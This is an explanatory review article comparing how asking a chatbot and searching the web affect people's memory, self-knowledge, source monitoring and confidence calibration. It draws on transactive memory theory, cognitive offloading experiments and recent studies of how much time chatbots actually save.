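# Asking a chatbot or searching the web: effects on memory, self-knowledge and trust in answers

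## What changes when a question goes to a chatbot instead of a search engine?

A search engine such as Google matches the words of a query against an index of web pages and returns a ranked list of links. In the strict sense, web search means only that list. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own reply using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. The analytics firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, as reported in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026).

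A chatbot does more of the work of answering a question than a search engine does, even when both lead to the same fact. Doing some of that work themselves may help people judge how much they know, remember where they learned it and decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have tested since the early 2010s whether access to a search engine changes memory and self-knowledge, and chatbots reopen that question.

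### The vocabulary

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires, as when someone sets a phone reminder for an appointment. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, count even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Looking up a date instead of trying to recall it is also offloading, and so is asking a chatbot for an explanation instead of working one out.

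Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on that judgement. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, gives the example of a student revising for an exam who keeps asking herself whether she knows the material well enough. If she wrongly thinks she knows a topic, she stops revising too early. Judging what she knows is monitoring, and deciding whether to continue is control. When a search engine or chatbot is available, control also includes deciding whether to look something up and whether to check the answer.

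Source monitoring is working out where a remembered idea came from, such as whether you took your medicine this morning or only thought about taking it. In their encyclopedia entry, Johnson and Mitchell (*Source Monitoring*) explain that a memory typically doesn't include a record of its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features. A memory full of sights and sounds feels like something that happened, while one with traces of mental effort feels like something imagined or thought out. People make more mistakes when the possible sources are similar.

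The last two terms, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity, concern confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a guest at a party meets twenty people and believes she has about 75% of their names right. If she has fifteen right, she is well calibrated. But she may have no idea which five names are wrong. In that case she lacks metacognitive sensitivity, because her confidence does not separate her right answers from her wrong ones. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses face-name pairs to make the same point. It adds the reverse case, in which someone always feels surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones but gives confidence ratings that are consistently too high or too low.

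### Why does bread go stale?

Bread goes stale partly because it dries out, but mostly because its starch, which swelled with water in the oven, slowly returns to a more ordered, crystalline form and makes the crumb firm. This happens faster in a refrigerator than on the kitchen counter.

Someone using a search engine first words a query, perhaps "why bread goes stale" or, if she half remembers something, "stale bread starch". The engine returns a ranked list of pages, such as a baking blog, a food-science page, an encyclopedia article and a forum thread. Ranking is a large part of the choosing, but she still has to pick a page, going by titles, site names and what she knows of the sites' reputations. Then she opens one and reads past the recipe to the relevant passage. If she opens two, the blogger may blame drying and the food scientist may blame starch, and she has to notice the conflict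 and settle it. She puts the answer together herself. If she doubts it, she can try another page or recall that a loaf in a sealed bag also goes hard.

With a chatbot, she types the whole question, much as she would ask a friend, and a few seconds later gets two paragraphs on starch, moisture and storage. She doesn't see a list of search results. The choosing, comparing and composing are done before she starts reading. Only checking is left to her, and unless the reply includes links, she has nothing on the screen to check it against. She can ask a follow-up question, but the answer comes from the same chatbot.

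*The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) divides work with a tool into input (framing the problem), transformation (carrying out the operation) and output (interpreting and verifying the result). A calculator takes over only the transformation, so someone splitting a restaurant bill still has to know which numbers to add and why to divide. A language model can work at every stage, from reframing the question to delivering text that already contains an interpretation. On this scheme, a search engine is closer to a calculator, because it finds and ranks pages but leaves the reader to interpret them.

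Voinea and colleagues also argue that the user's one remaining job, verification, gets harder. A calculator gives the right result if the inputs are right, but a language model picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so even a well-worded question can produce a fluent but misleading reply. The user therefore has to check the reply as well as the question.

People do not always do what each tool leaves to them. Many searchers click the top link and stop, and a careful chatbot user can ask for sources and open them. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) provides some of the closest evidence on what people do in practice. The study randomly assigned people from an online recruitment platform to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google over eight days. Participants used the assigned tool for at least ten minutes a day and then wrote a diary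 entry on how they had gone about it. The Google group added "-ai" to each query to remove Google's AI-written summary from the results. The researchers then coded the entries by the steps that people described.

| Step described in the diary entry | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow or personal query | 33% | 4% |
| Followed up with a query or link of their own | 37% | 28% |
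| Browsed without a specific need in mind | 9% | 44% |
| Filtered information by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Kept returning to a particular source | 0% | 19% |
| Checked against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Finished satisfied | 88% | 89% |

The steps that are less common in the ChatGPT column are mostly the ones the bread example would suggest. Judging credibility drops to zero, perhaps because there was only one source to judge. Some participants wrote that they meant to verify an answer but then described no verification. Chatbot users were not simply passive, since they followed up on their own initiative somewhat more often. The last row is the most interesting for the study of self-knowledge, because the two groups finished about equally satisfied even though the chatbot users had checked far less.

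These percentages are rough. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group completed the study. Each wrote several entries, so one person's habits can change a percentage. For example, two of the three ChatGPT entries that mention checking another source came from the same participant. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. People also leave things out of diaries, but forgetfulness alone is unlikely to explain a gap between none and 31%.

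### Where the two routes run together

Most people who use a search engine no longer see only a list of links. Google now often places an AI overview, a short AI-written summary, above its links. Google says these overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Someone who searches for why bread goes stale may read three sentences about starch at the top of the page and leave with roughly the answer a chatbot would have given her.

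Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, to test how much Google's AI summaries change search behaviour. A browser extension tracked participants' real browsing for two weeks while some saw Google's results with the summaries and others saw them without, according to the Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. Among 1,065 users of desktop Chrome, PPC Land reported, an overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%, but did not improve how people rated the experience. Readers could open the sources an overview cites and compare them, but few did. The cited links drew about 8% of all clicks, the researchers wrote in ProMarket. Clicks are only a rough measure of thinking, since someone can evaluate a summary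 without leaving the page, but a person who opens no pages has not compared one with another.

Many chatbots now search the web and put links beside their sentences. Google says that AI Mode, a conversational version of its search page, "bridges the gap" between a traditional search engine and conversational AI. AI Mode takes follow-up questions, supplies links, and breaks each question into many smaller searches, a method Google's *AI in Search* calls "query fan-out". One request can set off tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches, PPC Land reported. The user writes a question, on average three times the length of a traditional query according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage Numbers After One Year*, and the software writes the searches. AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to Goodwin's (2026) *Google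 AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

This affects how far the results of any experiment generalize. Participants who "used Google" in the 2010s chose among links, but those who used it in 2026 may have done that only because the researchers, like Mittal and colleagues, had them switch the summaries off. Knowing which steps participants did themselves is therefore more useful for explaining a result than knowing which brand of tool they used.

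### Four judgements that are easy to mix up

Once the person has an answer to the bread question and closes the window, they might be right or wrong about four separate things.

One question is what the user knows unaided, such as whether she could explain staling to a child without a screen. Asking her to explain it without the tool would test this. She may misjudge her own knowledge because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things (the illusion of explanatory depth) and to mistake the ease with which information comes to them (fluency) for knowledge.

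A person can accurately judge how well she did with a chatbot and still be badly wrong about what she knows without it. If she takes a ten-question baking quiz with a chatbot's help, her estimate of her score should be compared with the score she got with that help. She may expect nine with the chatbot and get nine, then expect eight without it and get four.

People also have to keep track of where an idea came from, which is called source monitoring. A month later she tells a friend not to keep bread in the refrigerator. She may have read that in a chatbot's reply, heard it from her grandmother, or worked it out from what she knew about starch. She can get the source wrong even if every fact she remembers is correct.

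Finally, she has to judge whether the tool's answer is right. This is a judgment about bread rather than about herself, but it still depends on her own knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about starch has little to check the answer against. It also depends on what she believes the tool is good at. Such beliefs are part of transactive memory, a shared memory system whose members know who knows what.

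The claim that "AI makes people overconfident" could refer to the first, second or last of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers usually ask people to answer a set of questions and to say, for each answer, how likely it is to be right. The simplest score is

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 6 out of 10 answers right is overconfident by 20 percentage points (80% − 60%). A negative difference means underconfidence.

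Because this is a difference between two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel out. A second score prevents that. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with more weight for fuller bins:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |mean confidence in the bin − proportion correct in the bin|

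Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that computer scientists often use this measure and call it expected calibration error. For sensitivity, they describe a different score, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

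Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Each says "90% sure" for five and "70% sure" for the other five, and gets six right.

| | Right among the five at 90% | Right among the five at 70% | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | +20 points | 30 points | 0.92 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | +20 points | 20 points | 0.50 |

Ana's calibration error is half of 10 points (she was 90% sure and always right) plus half of 50 points (she was 70% sure and right one time in five), which makes 30. Ben's is half of 30 plus half of 10, which makes 20. The two are equally overconfident overall, and Ben has the lower calibration error, but his confidence doesn't help him choose which answers to recheck. If each of them rechecks only the five answers marked 70%, Ana catches all four of her mistakes, while Ben catches two of his four. Sensitivity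 is therefore the measure that matters for deciding when to double-check a chatbot.

Sensitivity, meaning how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is also the hardest measure to compare across conditions. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that the same person looks more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. If someone guesses every answer, the right ones are luck, and no amount of self-insight could identify them. A tool that raises the number of right answers can therefore change the raw score while self-insight stays the same. Fleming and Lau propose a ratio called metacognitive efficiency. It divides the evidence that someone with perfect insight into their own answers would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings by the evidence that the person's answers show they had. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of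 the evidence was lost between answering and judging the answer. Fleming's later review reports that other researchers dispute whether even this ratio is fully independent of task performance.

Many experiments measure confidence only once, at the end, by asking participants how many questions they think they got right. This is quick and is enough to compute overconfidence. But if a participant answers twenty questions with a chatbot and guesses that she got seventeen right, researchers can't tell which three she would go back to.

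## Can a search engine or a chatbot be a memory partner, as another person can?

Transactive memory, a shared system in which each member knows who knows what, began as a theory about couples. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first described it in a 1985 chapter with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel, and then in *Transactive Memory* (1987). He proposed that two people who know each other well can remember more between them than either could alone, because each can leave some things to the other. Wegner and his student Adrian Ward later argued that the internet can take the other person's place, and that people who rely on it this way start to mistake its contents for their own knowledge.

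### How a couple shares a memory

Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, compared people who share the work of remembering to computers in a network and named three processes that make this sharing possible. Directory updating means learning what the other person is likely to know. Information allocation means passing new information to whoever is best placed to store it. Retrieval coordination means working out whom to ask, and in what order.

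Suppose a couple, Maya and Tom, are invited to a birthday party. Over the years, Maya has learned that Tom never forgets an address, and Tom has learned that Maya notices what people wear. When a friend calls Maya with the details, she remembers the dress code and tells Tom the address and time. On Saturday, he asks her whether he needs a tie, and she asks him where they are going. Wegner and Ward told a version of this story in Scientific American's *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories* (2013). Without each other's help, one partner wanders the streets in top hat and tails while the other arrives on time in a sweatshirt.

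Even strangers have a rough directory, because they guess what each other knows from age and sex. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes three ways partners improve on those guesses. They negotiate, as when one agrees to pay the bills and so becomes the person to ask about money. They judge who is more expert, for example by guessing that someone who likes the zoo knows about animals. They also notice who had access to the information, such as who took the call about the party.

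*One with the Cloud* (Ward, 2013) describes an early test reported in the 1985 chapter. Dating couples remembered more of a list than newly formed pairs did, and each partner mostly remembered items the other did not. Wegner and colleagues followed this up in 1991 with 59 couples who had been together for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences from seven categories, such as food, history and television, knowing that their recall would be scored as a pair. The researchers told half of the pairs which partner should remember which categories. The table gives the average number of items that at least one member of the pair recalled.

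| | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Without instructions, the couples did better than the strangers, although Wegner and colleagues called that result not particularly robust. The couples' drop when they were assigned a plan is better evidence for the theory, because an assigned plan should harm only people who already have a plan of their own. But the participants wrote down their answers separately, so the experiment shows partners dividing up what to store and doesn't test how they retrieve it through each other.

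A conversation recorded by Celia Harris and colleagues illustrates how two people can help each other retrieve a memory. A long-married couple were trying to name a show from their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier, and at first neither could. Then the wife remembered that John Hanson was in it, which prompted the husband to say "Desert Song", and she recognised the title at once.

### Ward's case for the internet

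Sparrow, Liu and Wegner first applied the theory to the internet in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). They argued that people rely on computers through the same processes by which they rely on each other. Ward's dissertation addressed the objection that a computer might only store information. He conceded that most storage devices make poor partners, because nobody can negotiate responsibilities with an encyclopedia, and a filing cabinet can't take in new information by itself or provide any unprompted.

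The internet has the same shortcomings, but Ward argued that its size makes them unimportant. People don't need to tell it a new fact, because the fact is probably online already. It doesn't need to provide information unprompted, because people know to look. They don't need to negotiate who remembers what, since the roles are obvious. The internet holds the facts, and people remember what isn't online, such as a private conversation.

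A partner, unlike a device, also seems to have a mind. Ward proposed that what matters is how a thing seems to the person using it, and that the internet can seem to have a mind because it communicates information so well. He pointed to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Jeeves, the virtual butler of the search site Ask.com. He thought that people form the relationship with Google, which he likened to a librarian, because nobody can picture the whole internet.

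In *Supernormal* (2013), Ward compared the internet to an artificial egg the size of a football. A goose will neglect its own egg for such an egg, because preferring larger eggs usually serves it well and no natural egg is that large. People likewise prefer memory partners who are well informed and easy to reach, and the internet is better than any friend on both counts. Ward therefore expected people to leave most facts to the internet and to store less both with friends and in their own heads.

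Ward also expected people to lose track of the boundary between their own knowledge and what they find online. Someone who asks a friend has to find the friend, ask the question and wait through some hesitation, so they can easily tell that the answer came from someone else. A search engine responds almost instantly and provides few such reminders. People also tend to search for things they feel they know but can't quite recall, so when they recognise the answer, they conclude that they already knew it. Ward predicted two effects, which he called "I did this" (taking credit for the answer) and "I am this" (believing one has a better memory). In his experiments the effects disappeared when the browser was artificially slowed, which fits his explanation.

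### Partner, notebook or neither

In *Cognition and the Web* (2018), the philosopher Richard Heersmink and the cognitive scientist John Sutton consider whether each of Wegner's processes applies to the Web. They accept that people keep a mental directory of what it contains. For example, someone can be confident that Wikipedia has an entry on Barack Obama without ever having opened it. But only the user learns anything in this relationship. The Web also cannot agree to take responsibility for a subject, which Wegner had made a condition for transactive memory.

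Allocation mostly doesn't happen, because other people put the information online before the user looked for it. Online calendars and personal film lists are exceptions. Even a notebook involves more allocation than most of the Web, because its owner wrote what is in it. During retrieval, a search engine's suggested queries look a little like the hints that the honeymoon couple gave each other, but they come from the user's location and from past searches by the user and others, not from a shared experience. Heersmink and Sutton conclude that each process occurs somewhere on the Web but that all three never occur together on one page. They prefer to call the Web a scaffold, meaning a support for memory that can be more or less closely integrated with its user.

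They also object that the dependence runs one way. Maya relies on Tom for addresses and he relies on her for dress codes, but a search engine does not rely on its user for such information. Kang and Malvaso (2024), in *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance*, make the related point that using the internet does not make people responsible for keeping information that others will need. That could affect memory directly, because Tom has a reason to learn addresses when he knows Maya will ask him for them, and using Google gives him no such reason.

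Ward's reply about obvious roles explains why a person might behave as if she had a partner, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a system with two members needs something from both of them. His claims about self-knowledge, however, require only a user who expects the answer to be available, makes less effort to store it and then misjudges whose knowledge it was. All of that can happen in one person's mind, and Heersmink and Sutton accept that people do learn what they can find online.

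A search engine user loses the correction that another person can provide. Tom keeps track of what Maya knows, so if she claims she knew the address all along, he can remind her that she asked him an hour ago. A search engine has at most a record of her queries, and it doesn't correct her when she takes credit for knowing the answer.

Kang and Malvaso also offer evidence for treating the internet as transactive memory. Among 36,542 people in a British household survey from 2011 to 2012, daily internet users remembered more words from a spoken list of ten than people who never went online, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers argue that remembering how to find things online exercises memory for events. This evidence is weak because the survey measured everyone only once, so people with better memories may have used the internet more, and because recalling a word list does not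 show whether people remember where they found a fact.

### How a chatbot measures up

A chatbot fits the conversational part of the theory much better than a search engine does. Heersmink and Sutton distinguish one-way information flow (reading a road sign), two-way flow (writing an appointment in a diary and reading it later) and reciprocal flow, in which each step depends on the one before (drafting a paper). Searching is mostly one-way. A conversation with a chatbot can be reciprocal, since the user can add a detail, reject a suggestion and try again. The wife with the honeymoon question could type that it was a musical with John Hanson in it, and the chatbot might well suggest *The Desert Song*. But Hanson starred in several musicals, and only someone who had been in the theatre could confirm which one the couple saw.

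Allocation is possible too, because some chatbots, including ChatGPT, can save details from earlier conversations and use them later. Maya could mention that her mother is allergic to penicillin and ask about it months afterwards, with less effort than filling in a form. But she may not know whether the chatbot saved the detail, and saving it isn't the same as taking responsibility for it. Tom would speak up in the doctor's office when the doctor started to write a prescription, while a chatbot usually won't use a saved detail until someone starts a conversation.

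Saved conversations also give a chatbot something like a directory of its user, which the Web lacked in Heersmink and Sutton's account. If the record shows that Maya is a baker, the chatbot can leave out the basics when she asks about bread. But the record contains only what she has typed. It may show that she once asked about starch, but not whether she could explain it today, so the chatbot can't correct her opinion of her own knowledge as Tom can.

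The chatbot does worst at helping the user keep a directory of who knows what. In their *Scientific American* article, Wegner and Ward imagine calling Ray about a clunking car and Marcie about the cast of *Casablanca*. A caller soon learns which person to ask about which subject. Search results allow some of this, because they show site names and a reader can learn to trust one site and avoid another. In the diary study by Mittal and colleagues, only the Google users described returning to a particular source. A chatbot answers questions about car repairs, films and tax law in the same voice, and it may sound equally sure about all of them.

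Using a chatbot does not easily teach a person what it is good at. If Ray is right about brakes, he is probably right about clutches, and he will still be right next year. A chatbot can answer a hard question well and then get an easier one wrong, it can answer differently when someone repeats the question, and an update can change what it does well. The user could learn its strengths only by checking many answers, which chatbot users seldom did in that study. Without those checks, she has no more specific guide than "ask the chatbot" for almost every subject.

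*Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* applies transactive memory to groups that include AI systems. It defines transactive memory as a group's knowledge and its beliefs about who knows what, which the group keeps up to date so that each task goes to the right member. By that definition, a chatbot could be a member of the group, but it would be a poor one while the group's beliefs about it are vague or wrong. The paper treats search engines as external aids to an individual's memory.

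### Two rival predictions

Ward's account explains why people might confuse online information with their own knowledge, and it leads to opposite predictions about chatbots depending on which part one emphasizes.

The first prediction is that people will mistake a chatbot's answer for their own knowledge more readily than they do search results. Ward blamed this confusion on speed and on the lack of reminders that the information came from elsewhere. A search still leaves some reminders, such as site names, but a chatbot removes most of them and gives an explanation the user could repeat word for word. Chatbot users should therefore rate their own memory and thinking more highly than search users do, and expect a higher score on a later quiz without help. The effect should be strongest for short factual questions, where people often feel they nearly know the answer. It should be weaker for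 long explanations of wholly unfamiliar things, where people have no such feeling for the answer to confirm.

The rival prediction is that a chatbot will keep the boundary between one's own knowledge and the outside source clear, because using one resembles asking a person. The user addresses it in full sentences, and it replies as "I", often under a name of its own. Ward held that asking another person draws attention to the outside source, and asking a chatbot may do the same. Research on source monitoring also supports this prediction, since people confuse sources more when the sources are alike, and a reply in another voice is less like one's own thought than a fact picked up from a web page. On this view, chatbot users should credit the chatbot and rate themselves no higher than search users do. They might even rate themselves lower, as people may after talking to a friend who knows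 far more than they do.

The theory gives a reason to doubt the second prediction. Ward cites Wegner's view that the boundary between one's own knowledge and a partner's can blur even when the partner is human, so a chatbot that seems like a person may still blur it. Asking an unfamiliar chatbot one question might feel like consulting a stranger, but after a year of daily use, asking it might feel closer to remembering.

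Since both predictions come from one theory, a supporter could explain either result afterwards. A fair test would hold the answer constant and vary how it reaches the user. One group could find a passage through links, a second could receive it from a chatbot that speaks as "I", and a third could read it as plain text with no name and no conversation. If absorption depends on ease, the plain text should raise self-ratings at least as much as the conversation does, and both should raise them more than the links. If a human manner protects against absorption, the conversation should raise self-ratings least. A group that uses no tool would show whether a chatbot changes self-ratings, but not whether it changes them more than a search engine does.

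## What makes people look things up instead of thinking?

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* treats the choice to use a tool instead of memory as partly a matter of metacognition. People offload more when a task would take a lot of thinking and when they doubt their own ability. They can judge that ability wrongly, so they may look up an answer they could easily have recalled, or trust their memory when they should have checked.

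### Comparing oneself with the tool

Looking something up is worth the trouble when

(tool's accuracy − own accuracy) × value of being right > cost of looking it up

Suppose a woman is playing a quiz that gives 10 points for each right answer. She can look answers up with a tool that is right 90% of the time, but the time and trouble are as bad for her as losing 3 points. Without the tool, she is right 70% of the time. Looking up an answer gains her (0.9 − 0.7) × 10 = 2 points on average, which is less than the 3 she loses, so she should answer from memory. But if she wrongly believes that she is right only half the time, she will expect to gain (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 points, and she will look it up. Each time she does so, she ends up with 6 points on average, after subtracting the 3 for time and trouble, instead of 7.

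She can make the same mistake by underestimating how many points a lookup takes away. If she thinks it takes only 1, a gain of 2 seems worth it. Overconfidence leads to the opposite mistake. If she is right half the time but thinks she is right 70% of the time, she answers from memory and averages 5 points, when looking things up would have earned her 6.

Thinking takes effort too. Gilbert's *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) presents a computational model in which anything a person holds in short-term memory takes up room that something else could have used. Setting a reminder takes a little physical effort, but there is almost no limit to how many a person can set. So the cost in the inequality is the extra cost of looking something up compared with thinking. If recalling an answer took 2 points' worth of effort, the lookup would cost the quiz player only 1 point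 more than thinking, and it would be worthwhile even if she knew exactly how good her memory was. A person who looks up something she knows has therefore not necessarily misjudged her memory.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research on AI-assisted decisions suggesting that people's confidence in themselves may influence their reliance on an AI more than their confidence in the AI does.

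### Experiments with reminders

Most of the careful tests of this account involve reminders, because researchers can work out what the best choice would have been. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of these experiments. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box on a screen in numerical order, but some circles have to go to a different side when their turn comes. Participants can try to remember which ones, or they can move those circles close to the correct side at the start as a reminder, much as people leave an umbrella by the front door.

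In one type of experiment, participants earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided, or fewer points per item if they use reminders. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders. She earns an average of 5.5 points per item from memory, so she should refuse reminders at 5 points per item and accept them at 6. To measure each person's accuracy, the researchers require memory on some trials and reminders on others. They then compare the person's free choices with the choices that would have earned the most points. In several studies, people chose reminders more often than was optimal.

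One reason is that people underrate their memories. Gilbert had participants do a task from memory, predict how well they would do, and then do it again with the option of setting reminders. Their accuracy and their predictions each helped forecast how many reminders they set. In one experiment, the predictions forecast the use of reminders even though they were unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.01). In another, the researchers gave some people easier practice trials, and described the same level of performance to some as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement. Easier practice and praise raised confidence without changing accuracy, and those who became more confident relied less on reminders. Because the researchers changed confidence directly, this is good evidence that it affects the choice.

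Confidence is only part of the explanation. People who received easy practice and praise became overconfident but still used too many reminders. They may have been avoiding mental effort, since paying people for good performance reduced the bias towards reminders without eliminating it. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* suggests that people also prefer certainty. Reminders almost always work, and many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.

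Habit matters too. When researchers first forced people to use either reminders or their own memory, people tended to stick with that method once they could choose freely. People also set fewer reminders when setting them took more physical effort, regardless of how much they had to remember (Chiu and Gilbert, 2023, *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*).

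People can know the limits of their memory and still not act on them. Children under nine predicted that they would forget more with three items to remember than with one, but they set reminders equally often in both cases. In the terms of the first section, they had good monitoring but poor control.

These experiments measure bias only in points, so a participant who accepts half a point less to avoid a tiring trial counts as biased, even though the trade may be worth it to her. The tasks also last only seconds, and a reminder contains only what the person put there, whereas someone who looks up a fact must also decide whether the tool is right.

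### When the web is at hand

Ferguson, McLean and Risko tested whether having the web available changes what people say they know. They asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and each person first said whether they knew the answer. Risko describes the two conditions in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*. In both, people who said they knew the answer gave it. People who said they didn't know had to look the answer up if they were in the internet condition, and otherwise moved on to the next question.

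People with web access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know, according to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*. The difference is small but in the less expected direction, because saying "I don't know" created extra work. Risko, one of the researchers, suggests that finding the right answer is rewarding, which may make people less keen to offer one that could be wrong. The researchers also speculated that being wrong might seem less acceptable when people can easily look up the answer.

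Neither explanation requires people to be mistaken about what they know. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer may reasonably give it when the alternative is to leave a blank, and check it when she can. But in some contexts people with web access also reported feeling they knew less, which suggests that access may affect monitoring as well as control. Ward predicted the opposite, an inflated self-opinion, but in people who had just found an answer, whereas these people were deciding whether to look for one.

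Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin tested whether searching leads to more searching. In three experiments, participants answered difficult trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution, either from memory or with Google. They then answered easier ones, such as what a baby goat is called, and could choose to use Google. Those who had already used Google were more likely to use it again. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) reports that they did so even when they had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod Touch. Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory* reports that the participants who had already used Google also spent less time trying to remember before they searched, and that 30% of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory.

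Looking up answers to difficult questions, such as the name of a king, should not have made participants worse at answering easy ones from memory, such as what a baby goat is called. Habit is a likely reason they kept searching, as in the reminder experiments. They may also have learned from the difficult questions that Google works, and they were more accurate when they searched. The result is slightly puzzling under Ward's theory, because people who overrate their own memories after searching should search less the next time. Searching could still increase both confidence and later searching if people feel well informed only while they have Google, or if habit outweighs confidence.

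Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*, reported a similar effect after six days of search training. Only 31 people completed the study, so it adds little to the evidence from Storm and his colleagues.

### How much time a chatbot seems to save

The experiments on chatbots suggest that people make a different mistake, misjudging how efficient the tool is to use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies (ones with plans recorded in advance) with 2,691 people in total. The tasks were simple and could be finished alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or writing a thank-you message. Participants could type into a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

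In one study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take and how much effort they would need, and 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned people in the second group to work alone or use a chatbot. Participants rated their effort on a seven-point questionnaire.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
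| Time saved by the chatbot | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort working alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with the chatbot | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by the chatbot | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted well how long they would take to work alone, but thought the chatbot would take half as long as it did. They were right about how much effort using the chatbot would take, but expected working alone to be harder than it was. Both mistakes made the chatbot seem more helpful than it was. It saved people 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower.

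Most of the extra time went to writing prompts, which took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply, which took 37.6, so a faster or more capable model would not necessarily make simple tasks much quicker. The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, and a person who cares more about effort than about a few seconds could sensibly use it. People had little reason to use it for accuracy, because the researchers rejected only 4.7% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or poor, compared with 2.3% from chatbot users.

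*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment by the same team with 1,237 people. Participants again predicted accurately how long they would take on their own, but they underestimated their time with AI by almost a minute. They reported less effort with the chatbot, but it saved them only about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easier ones. On one logic problem, people expected the chatbot to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer because its replies were long and hard to follow. People who used AI often were no better at predicting the time than people who seldom did. The second experiment doesn't independently confirm the first, since both come from one team and use much the same tasks.

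In another of the three preregistered studies, 498 people chose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer to use it on 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realize how much they use AI, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the second group consisted of different people, who stated a preference instead of estimating how often they would use it. The chat window was also right below the answer box, and the researchers counted a single prompt as use, even if the person was only curious or wanted to check an answer.

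The last study tested whether experience corrects these mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with the chatbot, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who had just used it chose it on 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The questionnaire group used the chatbot about as often as the group that had worked alone, so using the chatbot had raised its later use, and working alone had not lowered it.

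People who had used the chatbot also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, although most still agreed to some extent. Their judgements of effort did not change. A little experience within one session therefore made people's judgements of time modestly worse on a rating scale. This may be the same kind of habit that Storm found with Google, but the result doesn't show that months of chatbot use have the same effect.

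### Choosing between a chatbot and a search engine

These experiments each offered people one tool or none, so they do not show whether people are more likely to turn to a chatbot than to a search engine instead of using their own memory. Outside the laboratory, people usually have both. Under the rule, they would choose the option whose benefit most exceeds the effort it takes, and that option can differ from one question to the next. A search engine may well be quicker for a single fact, since search queries are usually shorter than chatbot prompts. A chatbot may be quicker for an explanation that would otherwise mean reading several pages.

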